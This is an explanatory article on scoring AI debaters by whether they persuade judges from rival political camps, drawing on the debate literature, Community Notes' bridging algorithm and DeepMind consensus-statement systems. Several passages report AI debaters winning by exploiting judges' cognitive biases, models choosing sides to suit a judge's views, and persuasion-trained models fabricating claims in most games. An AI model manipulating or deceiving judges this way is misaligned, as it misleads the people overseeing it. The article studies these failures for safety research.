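# Scoring AI Debaters by Whether They Persuade Judges of Opposing Political Camps

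## What is a cross-camp scoring rule, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides which answer wins. AI safety researchers study debate because it might let people supervise systems that know more than they do, and because debaters can be trained by rewarding them for winning. On political questions, though, judges tend to fall into camps, which are groups that share a party or a prior belief and usually disagree with one another. A debater can then win by pleasing the larger camp.

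Under a cross-camp scoring rule, a debater scores well only if it persuades judges in every rival camp. The rule is a proposed remedy for a problem with pooled scoring, which counts all judges together regardless of camp. Under pooled scoring, a large win in one camp can make up for a heavy loss in another. The cross-camp idea comes from work on how social media platforms rank posts.

### The debate game

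Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Training adjusts the debaters to win this zero-sum game more often, with a model playing against itself much as programs learned to play Go.

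The hope in "AI Safety via Debate" that a contest in persuasion will favor honesty rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. One of the paper's mathematical examples shows why that might be true. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too. Bob names the false half, and Alice has to split that one in turn. After a manageable number of rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A lie is hard to defend in this game because the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it.

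More generally, in complexity theory, perfect debaters would let a judge who can make only quick checks settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge saw a single answer with no opposing debater, it could settle only questions in NP, whose correct answers come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues treated this as an analogy, not a prediction about people. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier rather than a person. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, each revealing three pixels to the classifier. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose the six.

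### Questions without an answer key

The prime-number debate ends in something the judge can check. A debate about a carbon tax includes some checkable facts, such as what happened to emissions in countries that adopted one, but it also depends on how to weigh a tonne of avoided carbon against a higher heating bill, and on who ought to pay. Nobody has a set of correct answers to check those judgments against. Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken sentiment and refuse to give it up.

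Most later experiments have kept to questions with known answers. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge is told that the question has a single correct answer. The judge in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) decides whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses only domains where answers can be verified. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives a good reason for this practice. Debate is most useful where no other source of truth exists, since a model could be trained directly on such a source, but without one nobody can measure whether the debate reached the right answer.

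Without an answer key, the verdict depends more heavily on the judges' own beliefs. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues listed several possible remedies, the first of which was a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. As Irving and Askell pointed out, this pooled rule makes the verdict more reliable if judges are usually right, but less reliable if they are usually wrong. If eleven judges vote independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, but if each is right 40 percent of the time, that falls to about 25 percent. Partisans' votes are also not independent, because members of a camp tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps little. Irving and Askell feared that debate would correct good judges but make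 biased ones worse, and they imagined a system learning to put policy arguments in coded racial language because that convinced people.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily judges are swayed by something other than evidence, using 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in the reader, using padding, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (the pull of whatever one hears first). Among 369 human judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. No single trick reached statistical significance alone. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so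 the figure describes tricks already selected for persuasiveness. None of the tricks was political, but it would be surprising if judges who can be swayed on a detective story, where they have no side to support, relied more on evidence when their own party was involved.

AI debaters seem to adapt to their audience even without training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and recorded their opinions. Each model then chose a side to defend before a judge whose described character clashed with its recorded opinion. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. Each model faced only one judge, so it could favor that judge's views without the risk of putting off another.

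UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that both its own outline of a safety argument for debate and the research agenda of the AI company Anthropic identify systematic human error as a problem. It sketches one fix, which would let the debater attacking a claim overwrite a small fraction of the human judge's answers, so that the claim survives only if it can be defended despite that many errors. This suits errors that are rare and whose location is unknown, but partisan errors on partisan questions are common, and opinion polls can be used to predict roughly where they will occur.

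### One speech, two camps

An identity appeal is an argument that works by signalling whose side it is on, and not by giving evidence or reasons. Imagine a debate on whether a country should adopt a carbon tax, before sixty judges from a Green camp and forty from a Rural camp. The debater in favour could say: "People who respect science support this tax. The ones fighting it are the same crowd who laughed at every warning we ever gave." Nothing in that bears on whether the tax would work. It delights the Greens and insults everybody else in the room. The debater could instead explain how far a tax of a given size should cut emissions, and how a rebate would return the money to households with long drives and cold houses. Suppose the votes fall like this:

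| Speech for the tax | Green camp (60 judges) | Rural camp (40 judges) | All judges pooled | Weaker camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity appeal | 54 votes (90%) | 4 votes (10%) | 58% | 10% |
| Evidence and rebate | 33 votes (55%) | 22 votes (55%) | 55% | 55% |

The insult wins 58 to 55 under the pooled rule, but the rebate speech wins 55 to 10 under a cross-camp rule that scores each speech by its support in whichever camp likes it less.

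Balancing the panel does not reliably solve this problem. With fifty judges from each camp and the same percentages, the insult's score falls to 50 percent and the rebate speech wins under the pooled rule too. But an appeal that won 95 percent of the Greens and kept 20 percent of the Rurals would score 57.5 percent and beat the rebate speech. Under a pooled rule, a debater can always trade one camp's votes for the other's. A cross-camp rule prevents this, but it also gives each camp something close to a veto.

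### Borrowed from social media

The idea comes from bridging-based ranking, which Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe in *Bridging Systems*. Most social media feeds rank posts by engagement, so a user sees what similar users have clicked on, liked or shared, no matter what anyone else thinks of it. Ovadya and Thorburn argue that such systems can be biased toward division, since outrage draws attention, and attention brings money and power. They report that people who write online messages for politicians say they need inflammatory language to compete. In its simplest form, bridging-based ranking puts a post that members of both parties liked at the top of the feed and the most divisive post at the bottom. Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on the platform X, uses a related method to find corrections that are approved by people who usually disagree.

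Ovadya and Thorburn wanted to increase understanding and trust across divides so that people could argue, deliberate or cooperate productively. Their purpose was not to find the truth, and they say explicitly that bridging does not mean getting everyone to believe the same things. One success they have in mind is a reader who keeps all their opinions but finds the other side's less alien than they had supposed. They also discuss bridging outside feeds, in online public consultations and in citizens' assemblies, where a trained facilitator does some of what the ranking formula does.

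The idea serves a different purpose in debate than in a feed. A feed can rank a divisive post lower and show another in its place without any reader having to decide which was correct. A debate has two fixed, opposing sides, and usually someone wants a verdict at the end.

### Three things the rule might deliver

People may favor a cross-camp rule because they hope for less exploitation of identity, more accurate verdicts, or verdicts that both camps accept as fair. A rule could achieve one of these without the others.

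The rule most directly discourages identity appeals, since a speech that wins one camp by insulting the other now loses more than it gains. A researcher could test this by counting such appeals in the transcripts and checking whether they still help a debater win. But the rule does not ensure that the more accurate debater wins. If both the Greens and the Rurals wrongly believe that the revenue from the tax would go abroad, a debater who builds on that mistake can win both camps without mentioning party. If the evidence strongly supports the tax but the Rural judges will not change their minds, the rule denies the win to the side that is right. Only questions with an answer key can show how often these failures happen, but the rule is intended for questions without one.

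Acceptance is closest to what Ovadya and Thorburn were after, and it has to be measured separately, by asking the losing camp whether it accepts the verdict. Two groups may accept a vague verdict that settles nothing, and the losers may think a correct verdict was rigged even when it was argued on the evidence alone. An experiment that reports success on one of the three has not shown anything about the other two.

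### Has anyone tried it?

As of December 2026, no published AI debate experiment appears to have used a cross-camp rule to reward debaters. Until recently hardly any could have, because earlier experiments relied on one judge at a time, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their own study used panels that voted or deliberated, and in some cases panels of AI judges with opposed beliefs had to agree on an answer. But the debaters were not trained, so none was rewarded for persuading both groups. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists pooled ratings, confidence weighting and discussion among raters as open questions, but does not mention scoring by camp. It also assumes that the quality of the outputs being judged can in principle be known, which may not be true for many political questions.

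The existing evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from debates whose organisers sorted the judges by prior belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge debates about factual claims. Accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent in the mainstream group and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent among the sceptics. So a debate can move two opposed groups toward the truth by about the same amount, at least when the correct answer is already known and neither debater gains by dividing the two groups.

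Pooling judges' votes can work well. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, 507 human judges considered little-known scientific and technological developments, with roughly half starting from a true general belief and half from a false one. A majority vote was right 62.5 percent of the time after the debate, up from 43.1 percent before it. A vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3 percent, the highest accuracy of any procedure the study tried with human judges. Carro and colleagues were concerned with judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Appeals to political identity are an example, but two of the study's topics, mirror life and supersonic aircraft, give people little reason to vote with their party.

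Other evidence on cross-group approval comes from settings without debate, including Community Notes, AI systems that draft statements for a divided group to endorse, and online consultations. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), for example, uses data from Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's comments, and gives each comment the approval rate of whichever of two opinion groups liked it less. The last column of the carbon tax table is calculated the same way, but Polis participants vote on single comments, and no opponent replies.

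Some training experiments use related rewards. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes one in which an AI judge rates a model's answer for political slant on a five-point scale, and the middle rating gets the highest reward. This differs from a cross-camp rule because it relies on a single judge's opinion of what counts as balanced rather than the approval of two camps, and because the model has no opponent.

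*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's only reward was the change it produced in a listener's belief. After 100 training steps against a stubborn listener, the models went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six. They used false information in nearly every game with that listener and in about 73 percent of games with a neutral one. These figures do not carry over directly to debate, where an opponent can expose invented claims. But a cross-camp rule ties a debater's reward to the judges who are hardest to move, and the models in this experiment fabricated most with the stubborn listener.

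## How does Community Notes find notes that opposing camps accept?

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter, and has since applied cross-camp scoring to more than two million notes. Volunteers write notes to correct or add context to posts they think misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. Raters do not declare a party. The algorithm infers from their ratings who tends to disagree with whom, then gives higher scores to notes that get more approval than shared viewpoints would explain.

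### Predicting each rating

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm. It uses matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use to guess which items a customer will like. Imagine a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. A cell holds 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, and most cells are empty because nobody rates more than a sliver of the notes. The algorithm tries to reproduce the filled cells with one equation:

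predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for how readily people rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ accounts for a rater's leniency, since some people approve of nearly everything. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of disagreement. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept, iₙ, is the part of a note's approval that leniency and viewpoint do not explain.

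Community Notes scores each note by its intercept alone, so a note has the same score for all readers. A recommender system would use the whole sum to pick items each customer would like.

The algorithm finds the scale that best accounts for the pattern of ratings, without using political labels. The scale's direction is arbitrary, so a positive factor could belong to either side. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the learned factor with independent data on ideology in 13 countries and found that it lines up with the division between left and right. However, a single scale may not capture every kind of disagreement.

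### Why the intercept carries a heavier penalty

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together, so as to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σ iᵤ² + Σ iₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σ fᵤ² + Σ fₙ²)

The first sum measures the prediction error. The other terms are penalties that keep each number close to zero unless the ratings justify moving it. Some penalty was necessary because the median note received only four ratings in the first 45 weeks. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately made the penalty on intercepts five times the penalty on factors, so that viewpoint would explain as much of the ratings as it could before a note got any credit. They chose this because they were more worried about showing a bad note than about missing a good one.

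Suppose that earlier ratings have placed the Green raters from the carbon tax debate at +1 and the Rural raters at −1, that the baseline is 0.5, and that everyone has average leniency. Four Greens rate a new note, and all four call it helpful. The note may be good, or it may simply suit Greens. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well, so the penalties determine how the approval is divided between the note's intercept and its factor. Minimizing the total of error and penalties puts five sixths of the explained approval into the factor, which comes out at 0.41, and leaves an intercept of only 0.08. If both penalties were 0.03, the approval would split evenly and the intercept would be 0.25.

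If a Rural rater who also calls the note helpful replaces one of the four Greens, the note still has four helpful votes out of four, but its intercept rises to 0.48. A large positive factor would wrongly predict that the Rural rater disliked the note, so viewpoint can no longer explain the approval.

### Two notes with equal approval

The same arithmetic distinguishes between two notes that would tie in a simple vote. Three Greens and one Rural rate both notes. All three Greens but not the Rural approve of the partisan note, while two Greens and the Rural approve of the cross-camp note, so each note has 75 percent approval.

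| Note | Green A (+1) | Green B (+1) | Green C (+1) | Rural D (−1) | Average approval | Note's factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Cross-camp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% | −0.16 | 0.32 |

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) gives a formula that makes the last column easy to check. The formula subtracts the baseline, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term from each rating, adds up the remainders, and divides the total by the number of ratings plus the penalty of 0.15. For the partisan note, the viewpoint term accounts for almost everything, leaving about 0.005 for each Green and −0.005 for the Rural. The total is 0.01, which divided by 4.15 is practically zero. For the cross-camp note, the remainders are 0.66, 0.66, −0.34 and 0.34. They add up to about 1.31, which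 divided by 4.15 is 0.32.

The example takes the raters' positions as given because two notes are too few to show that A, B and C belong together. The real algorithm estimates the parameters of raters and notes at the same time, which is possible because most raters have judged many notes. A rater with little history gets a factor near zero, as if they were neutral. Goyal and colleagues point out that this is a weakness, because approval from apparently neutral raters counts heavily towards the intercept. A note approved by four raters with factors of zero would score 0.48, as much as the note that won over both camps, even if all four were partisans who had just joined. Debate judges recruited for one afternoon would also have little history, so the organisers would have to learn their leanings some other way.

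### An average across camps, not a minimum

The intercept corrects for an unbalanced crowd, but strong support in one camp can still offset weak support in the other. Suppose large, equal numbers of Greens and Rurals, still at +1 and −1, rate a note. The viewpoint terms cancel, and the intercept is roughly the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the baseline. A max-min rule, like the one behind the last column of the carbon tax table, counts only the support in whichever camp supports the note less.

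The two rules can disagree. The carbon tax appeal, which won 95 percent of Greens and 20 percent of Rurals, would beat the evidence-based speech, which won 55 percent of each, in a pooled vote. It would also have the higher intercept, about 0.08 compared with 0.05. Neither speech would come close to the 0.40 that Birdwatch required before showing a note. With a baseline of 0.5, a score of 0.40 means average approval of 90 percent across the two camps, so approval in either camp could not fall below 80 percent. With a baseline of 0.3, the required average drops to 70 percent, so a note could pass with the approval of all of one camp and 40 percent of the other.

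Much of the protection against one-sided notes comes from the high score a note needs before it is shown. Community Notes can set this threshold high because it doesn't have to show any note. If a debate must have a winner, two low scores would still have to be compared, and the divisive speech could win.

### From a score to a label

Birdwatch labelled a note "currently rated helpful" if its intercept was at least 0.40 and "currently rated not helpful" if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between were labelled "needs more ratings". Most notes were highly polarised, but the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts tended to have factors near zero.

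The algorithm ran twice. For the first run, Wojcik and colleagues kept only raters with at least ten ratings and notes with at least five, which left 7,088 notes, 3,261 raters and 124,241 ratings. This run produced provisional labels for the notes. The second run kept only raters whose valid ratings matched those labels at least 66 percent of the time. A valid rating had to be among the first five on a note and made within 48 hours of the note's appearance, so that raters could not improve their match rate by copying a published result. Ratings of notes still labelled "needs more ratings" did not count.

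Raters who also wrote notes, once those notes had enough ratings, also had to have at least five helpful notes for each unhelpful one and an average intercept of at least 0.05. Together, the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The second run then scored the remaining 5,787 notes and set the final labels.

This filter makes it harder for careless or hostile raters to distort the result, but it scores raters by their agreement with the algorithm's provisional labels, so a rater who is right when a label is wrong loses credit. The equivalent in a debate would be to dismiss judges who often dissented from earlier cross-camp verdicts. If one camp dissented more often than the other, the panel would gradually lose judges from that camp, even though the rule is meant to secure agreement from both.

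### What the Birdwatch surveys found

Wojcik and colleagues all worked for Twitter and were evaluating their employer's product. They published the code and the ratings, and a researcher who had not directly developed the algorithm did the analysis. Their evidence comes from surveys of Twitter users outside the Birdwatch program and a later experiment on the live platform.

After a pilot, the team surveyed 7,387 people in December 2021 to choose among algorithms, and 15,935 people in April 2022 to evaluate the chosen one. Each respondent saw a potentially misleading tweet. One randomly chosen group saw only the tweet and another saw it with a note, and both said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet with the note and said whether the note was helpful.

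The December survey compared matrix factorisation with Birdwatch's earlier rule, which pooled all ratings and approved a note if at least 84 percent of them were helpful. People who saw notes chosen by the earlier rule were 22 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by matrix factorisation, the reduction was 41 percent.

The cross-camp method's apparent advantage is large, but the comparison was not clean because the two rules picked notes on partly different tweets. Without any note, about 32 percent of respondents agreed with the tweets in the matrix factorisation set, against about 23 percent in the other set, so there was more false belief to correct in the first set. The 84 percent rule was also barely selective within this survey, since its notes accounted for 4,027 of the 4,512 responses, against 1,081 for matrix factorisation.

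In April the reduction for notes chosen by matrix factorisation was 26 percent. A smaller reduction than in December was likely, because the method that wins a comparison has usually been somewhat lucky, and because some of the April notes scored between 0.30 and 0.40, too low for public display. The 84 percent rule was not tested again in April, so the head-to-head result comes only from the December survey.

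The results by party matter most for a cross-camp rule. These are the shares who found the notes at least somewhat helpful in the December survey:

| Party | Notes chosen by the 84% rule | Notes chosen by matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% (± 3) | 75% (± 6) |
| Independents | 41% (± 5) | 51% (± 9) |
| Republicans | 35% (± 6) | 47% (± 12) |

Wojcik and colleagues summarise the gain over the baselines as about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans. This is a desirable pattern, since the less satisfied camp gains more and the other loses nothing. But the margins of error are wide and the ranges overlap in every row, so the data are also compatible with a much smaller gain for Republicans. In the larger April survey, 78 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans found the notes helpful, a gap of 30 points even though the notes were selected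 for broad appeal.

The notes affected belief more evenly. In April, the researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how far a note reduced agreement with the tweet, so a correction can evidently weaken a false belief even in a camp that does not much like the correction. Both parties also became more likely to agree with the note's own claim, though the shift, which the researchers measured in log-odds, was about twice as large among Democrats.

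The notes' effect depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether respondents agreed with its claim, the notes had no significant effect. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because they think it reflects some larger truth. Anyone running a political debate would also have to choose what to ask the judges, and that choice could change the verdict.

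The surveys cannot show whether the algorithm keeps out false notes, because the researchers removed three notes with factual errors on matters of public interest before each survey to avoid misinforming respondents. The surveys also concerned tweets that someone had flagged as misleading. Most such tweets contain a claim that one can look up, which isn't possible for a question like whether a carbon tax is fair.

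### Likes and reposts

The experiment on the live platform ran from late July to late September 2022. Twitter made notes visible to 20 percent of its US users and compared those users with others who could not see any notes. About 2.4 million people in the first group paused on at least one tweet with a note. They were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet such tweets. Wojcik and colleagues think the true effect was larger, because delays in the data led them to put some users in the wrong group.

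This is better evidence about behavior than a survey can give, since people were using Twitter as they normally would. But it compares notes with no notes, so it does not show that notes chosen for cross-camp approval did more than notes chosen by majority vote would have. Later research found similar effects from notes in general. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on the program at its present owner, SpaceXAI.

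### The system in 2026

Community Notes is still built around the original equation. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) rebuilt the basic model from 212.9 million public ratings by about 1.07 million raters. When they checked an earlier, smaller fit by pairing notes X had published with notes it had rejected, the published note had the higher intercept 99.3 percent of the time. X publishes only about 11 percent of notes, and most of the others end up with no decision.

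X has since supplemented the equation with other models and checks. Alongside the core model, it runs expansion models and models for particular groups of raters and particular topics, and each still represents viewpoint as a single number. According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), X began testing a new way of combining ratings in November 2025 in response to complaints that notes appeared too slowly. Andreou and Sirivianos list a "Gaussian" aggregation method among the current components.

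Community Notes now also requires a note's factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, so a high intercept is not enough if the note leans too far to one side. This helps with the weakness of an average, since it can stop a note that one camp loves and the other merely tolerates, but it does not turn the score into a max-min rule.

Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) describes a similar check within topics, because people who disagree about politics in general may line up differently on, say, a football rivalry. The system sorts posts into topics using a short list of words for each, plus a classifier for posts that the words miss, and fits the same equation to each topic separately. A note cannot be labelled helpful if its intercept within its topic is below 0.25 or its factor there is above 0.5 or below -0.5, whatever its overall scores. The topic model can change a note's label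 only if at least five raters on each side of that topic's scale have rated it.

Community Notes also still filters raters, requiring a minimum score of 0.66 for agreement with provisional labels, according to its *contributor scores* page. The system lowers the standing of people who rate a note as helpful when other raters broadly agree that it is abusive, and this penalty became harsher in February 2024. X's engineers evidently did not trust the cross-camp score alone to deal with abuse. This suggests penalising insults separately in debates rather than relying on the need to please both camps to remove them.

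Community Notes rescores notes as new ratings arrive, so a note can lose its helpful label after X has already shown it (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). To make this rarer, the system holds back every note for at least 30 minutes, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the label will not last. The model's inputs include how the helpful ratings are spread across viewpoints and whether they came in a burst. Its predictions can only delay a note, and the final decision still depends on matrix factorisation. The label is normally fixed after two weeks.

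Miller and colleagues report that although the formal minimum is five ratings, a note now needs about ten in practice before it can be shown, and that 54 percent of the notes still waiting for a decision have fewer. AI systems have been able to write notes since September 2025, but human ratings still determine which ones appear.

Goyal and colleagues propose a further change that would give more weight to raters whose judgments track a note's quality after accounting for viewpoint. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their version matched the standard model's accuracy with 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings. They had no independent measure of which notes were good, so they measured accuracy by how close a note's score came to the one it eventually reached with many more ratings. The change would help a debate organiser who had only a few judges, provided those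 judges had long rating histories.

Even on X, a small share of raters supplies most of the ratings. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos studied, the most active 1 percent of raters supplied 23 percent of the ratings, and the most active 10 percent supplied 62 percent. These heavy users strongly influence the scale on which disagreement is measured, and therefore which notes count as accepted by both sides.

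## How do AI systems write statements that a divided group will endorse?

An AI system can read what each member of a divided group thinks and write a consensus statement, a new text that as many of them as possible will endorse, whereas Community Notes chooses among notes that volunteers have already written. Researchers at Google DeepMind built two systems that write consensus statements, one in 2022 and one in 2024. Each drafts many statements, predicts how every member would react to each draft, and uses those predictions to select one. The designers therefore had to decide how much the least satisfied member should count, which is also the central choice in a cross-camp rule.

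### Sixteen drafts and a prediction

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five. Each member wrote a short opinion on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits or renationalise the railways. For each question, a language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements based on the question and the group's opinions.

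A second model, called a reward model, read one person's opinion alongside one draft and predicted how strongly that person would agree with the draft. A social welfare function, a formula that combines individual scores into a group score, then ranked the drafts, and the group saw the top-ranked one.

Both models learned from participants' ratings. People rated earlier drafts for quality and agreement on seven-point scales, and the researchers fine-tuned the writing model (trained it further) on the drafts rated high for quality. They ignored agreement at this stage so that the drafts would keep taking a variety of stances. They trained the reward model on pairs of drafts that the same person had rated differently, to predict which one that person preferred.

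### The average member or the unhappiest one

The utilitarian welfare function scores a draft by the group's mean agreement. The max-min function, also called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, scores it by the agreement of whoever agrees least. Both belong to one family of formulas:

W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0, W is the mean score. As α grows, low scores matter more, and in the limit only the lowest one counts. At α = 1, W is instead defined as the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores.

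Suppose three Greens and two Rurals rate three statements about a carbon tax from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Three Greens | Two Rurals | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tax now, with the money spent on clean energy | 7, 7, 7 | 3, 2 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 2 |
| A tax whose revenue goes back to households | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Further study before any decision | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4 |

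The mean selects the high tax because three delighted Greens outweigh two unhappy Rurals. Max-min selects further study, the vaguest option, which hardly anyone likes but nobody rejects. The geometric mean selects the rebate.

Max-min here protects individuals, so one stubborn person can block a statement that everyone else in their camp likes. A cross-camp rule based on each camp's overall support would be less sensitive to a single judge.

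### The statements were popular

Bakker and colleagues ran their main tests with the utilitarian function. In one comparison with 224 participants, the group's mean rating was higher for the full system than for the same language model without fine-tuning 79.9 percent of the time when the researchers had shown the plain model examples of good statements, and 82.0 percent when they had not. The full system also beat a fine-tuned model that produced a single draft with no selection, but by a smaller margin.

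Participants also rated one another's original opinions. The best-rated AI statement beat the best-rated human opinion 65 percent of the time. The comparison favored the AI, because the people were stating their own views rather than looking for a compromise.

The results on divisive questions are more relevant to rival camps. In 40.8 percent of the rounds that began with members on opposite sides, the system produced at least one statement that every member agreed with at least "somewhat", compared with 31.9 percent for the fine-tuned model without selection. The statements were also tailored to the group, not just generally agreeable. When the researchers secretly left someone's opinion out of the prompt, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, while ratings of quality hardly changed.

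### Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference

Bakker and colleagues then had the system choose drafts by the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum, and asked people to rate the winners. The drafts chosen by the minimum did not have the highest minimum ratings, and those chosen by the mean did not have the highest average, although both would be expected if the choice of function mattered. Only one of the nine comparisons had a confidence interval that excluded chance. In that comparison, the drafts chosen by the mean had higher minimum ratings than those chosen by the minimum, but one such result in nine could easily be luck.

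Bakker and colleagues suspect that choosing by the mean already helps the least satisfied member, so the functions tend to favour the same drafts. Their example about whether to ban smoking in the home fits this explanation. The utilitarian system's statement proposed banning smoking in public places but leaving people free to decide at home. Two of the four members strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and the one who had wanted a ban somewhat disagreed. None of the three rival models' statements had a higher minimum rating, so max-min could not have chosen a better one from those the group rated. About half of the questions in the main evaluation did not divide their group at all, which would also bring the mean and the minimum closer together.

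The reward model's training may have contributed too. The model learned only which of two drafts a person preferred, so nothing in its training fixed how high that person's scores should be overall. If its predictions for someone are too high by the same amount on every statement, the statement with the highest mean stays the same, but the one with the highest minimum can change. Suppose the predictions for both Rurals in the table were two points too high on every statement. Each statement's mean would rise by 0.8, and the high tax would still win. But the minimums would become 4, 5 and 4, and max-min would switch from further study to the rebate.

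*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a more extreme version of this problem, in which one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. An egalitarian rule should rank the first response higher. But if people only say which response they prefer, the vote is tied, just as it would be if nobody cared either way. Bakker and colleagues had richer data because each participant rated six drafts, but converting the ratings into pairwise comparisons discarded the information about how satisfied anyone was. Debate organisers can avoid this problem by counting real votes in each camp, although it could return if they trained debaters against a model's predictions of those votes.

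Another possible explanation is that 16 drafts from one model offer too little choice. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) applied the max-min goal while the statement was being written. Their best method builds several versions of a statement piece by piece and at each step keeps those that score best for the least satisfied participant. They scored a statement for each participant by giving a small language model that person's opinion and measuring the model's perplexity on the statement, which is lower when the model is more likely to write those words. Across three questions, the perplexity for the least satisfied participant averaged 2.87 with this method and 6.35 for the best of four finished drafts.

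This suggests a wider search can find statements with better max-min scores. But no people rated these statements, and the same small model both guided the search and graded the results. In a separate check against ratings by 42 people, Blair and Larson found a fairly low correlation between such scores and human agreement.

The null result should lower expectations for max-min scoring when the options are similar. A single model that writes every draft from everyone's opinions will seldom produce one that delights half the group and insults the rest. Debaters may well do so if it helps them win, and a speech like the insult in the carbon tax debate would score very differently under the mean than under the minimum. The experiment included few if any such options, so it doesn't show whether max-min scoring would help with them.

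### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's later system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five.

The Habermas Machine also drafts 16 statements and predicts each member's reaction, but it converts the predictions into rankings and holds a simulated election. It uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs and always elects a statement that a majority prefers to each of the others. Rankings remove the need to assume that one person's "agree" is as strong as another's. Repeating the process gives several finalists, which the members themselves rate and rank. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy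 and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the system infers whether people approve of the candidates instead of asking them, so a wrong prediction can eliminate a good draft before anyone sees it.

Each member next writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the group ranks. Members then choose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to one another.

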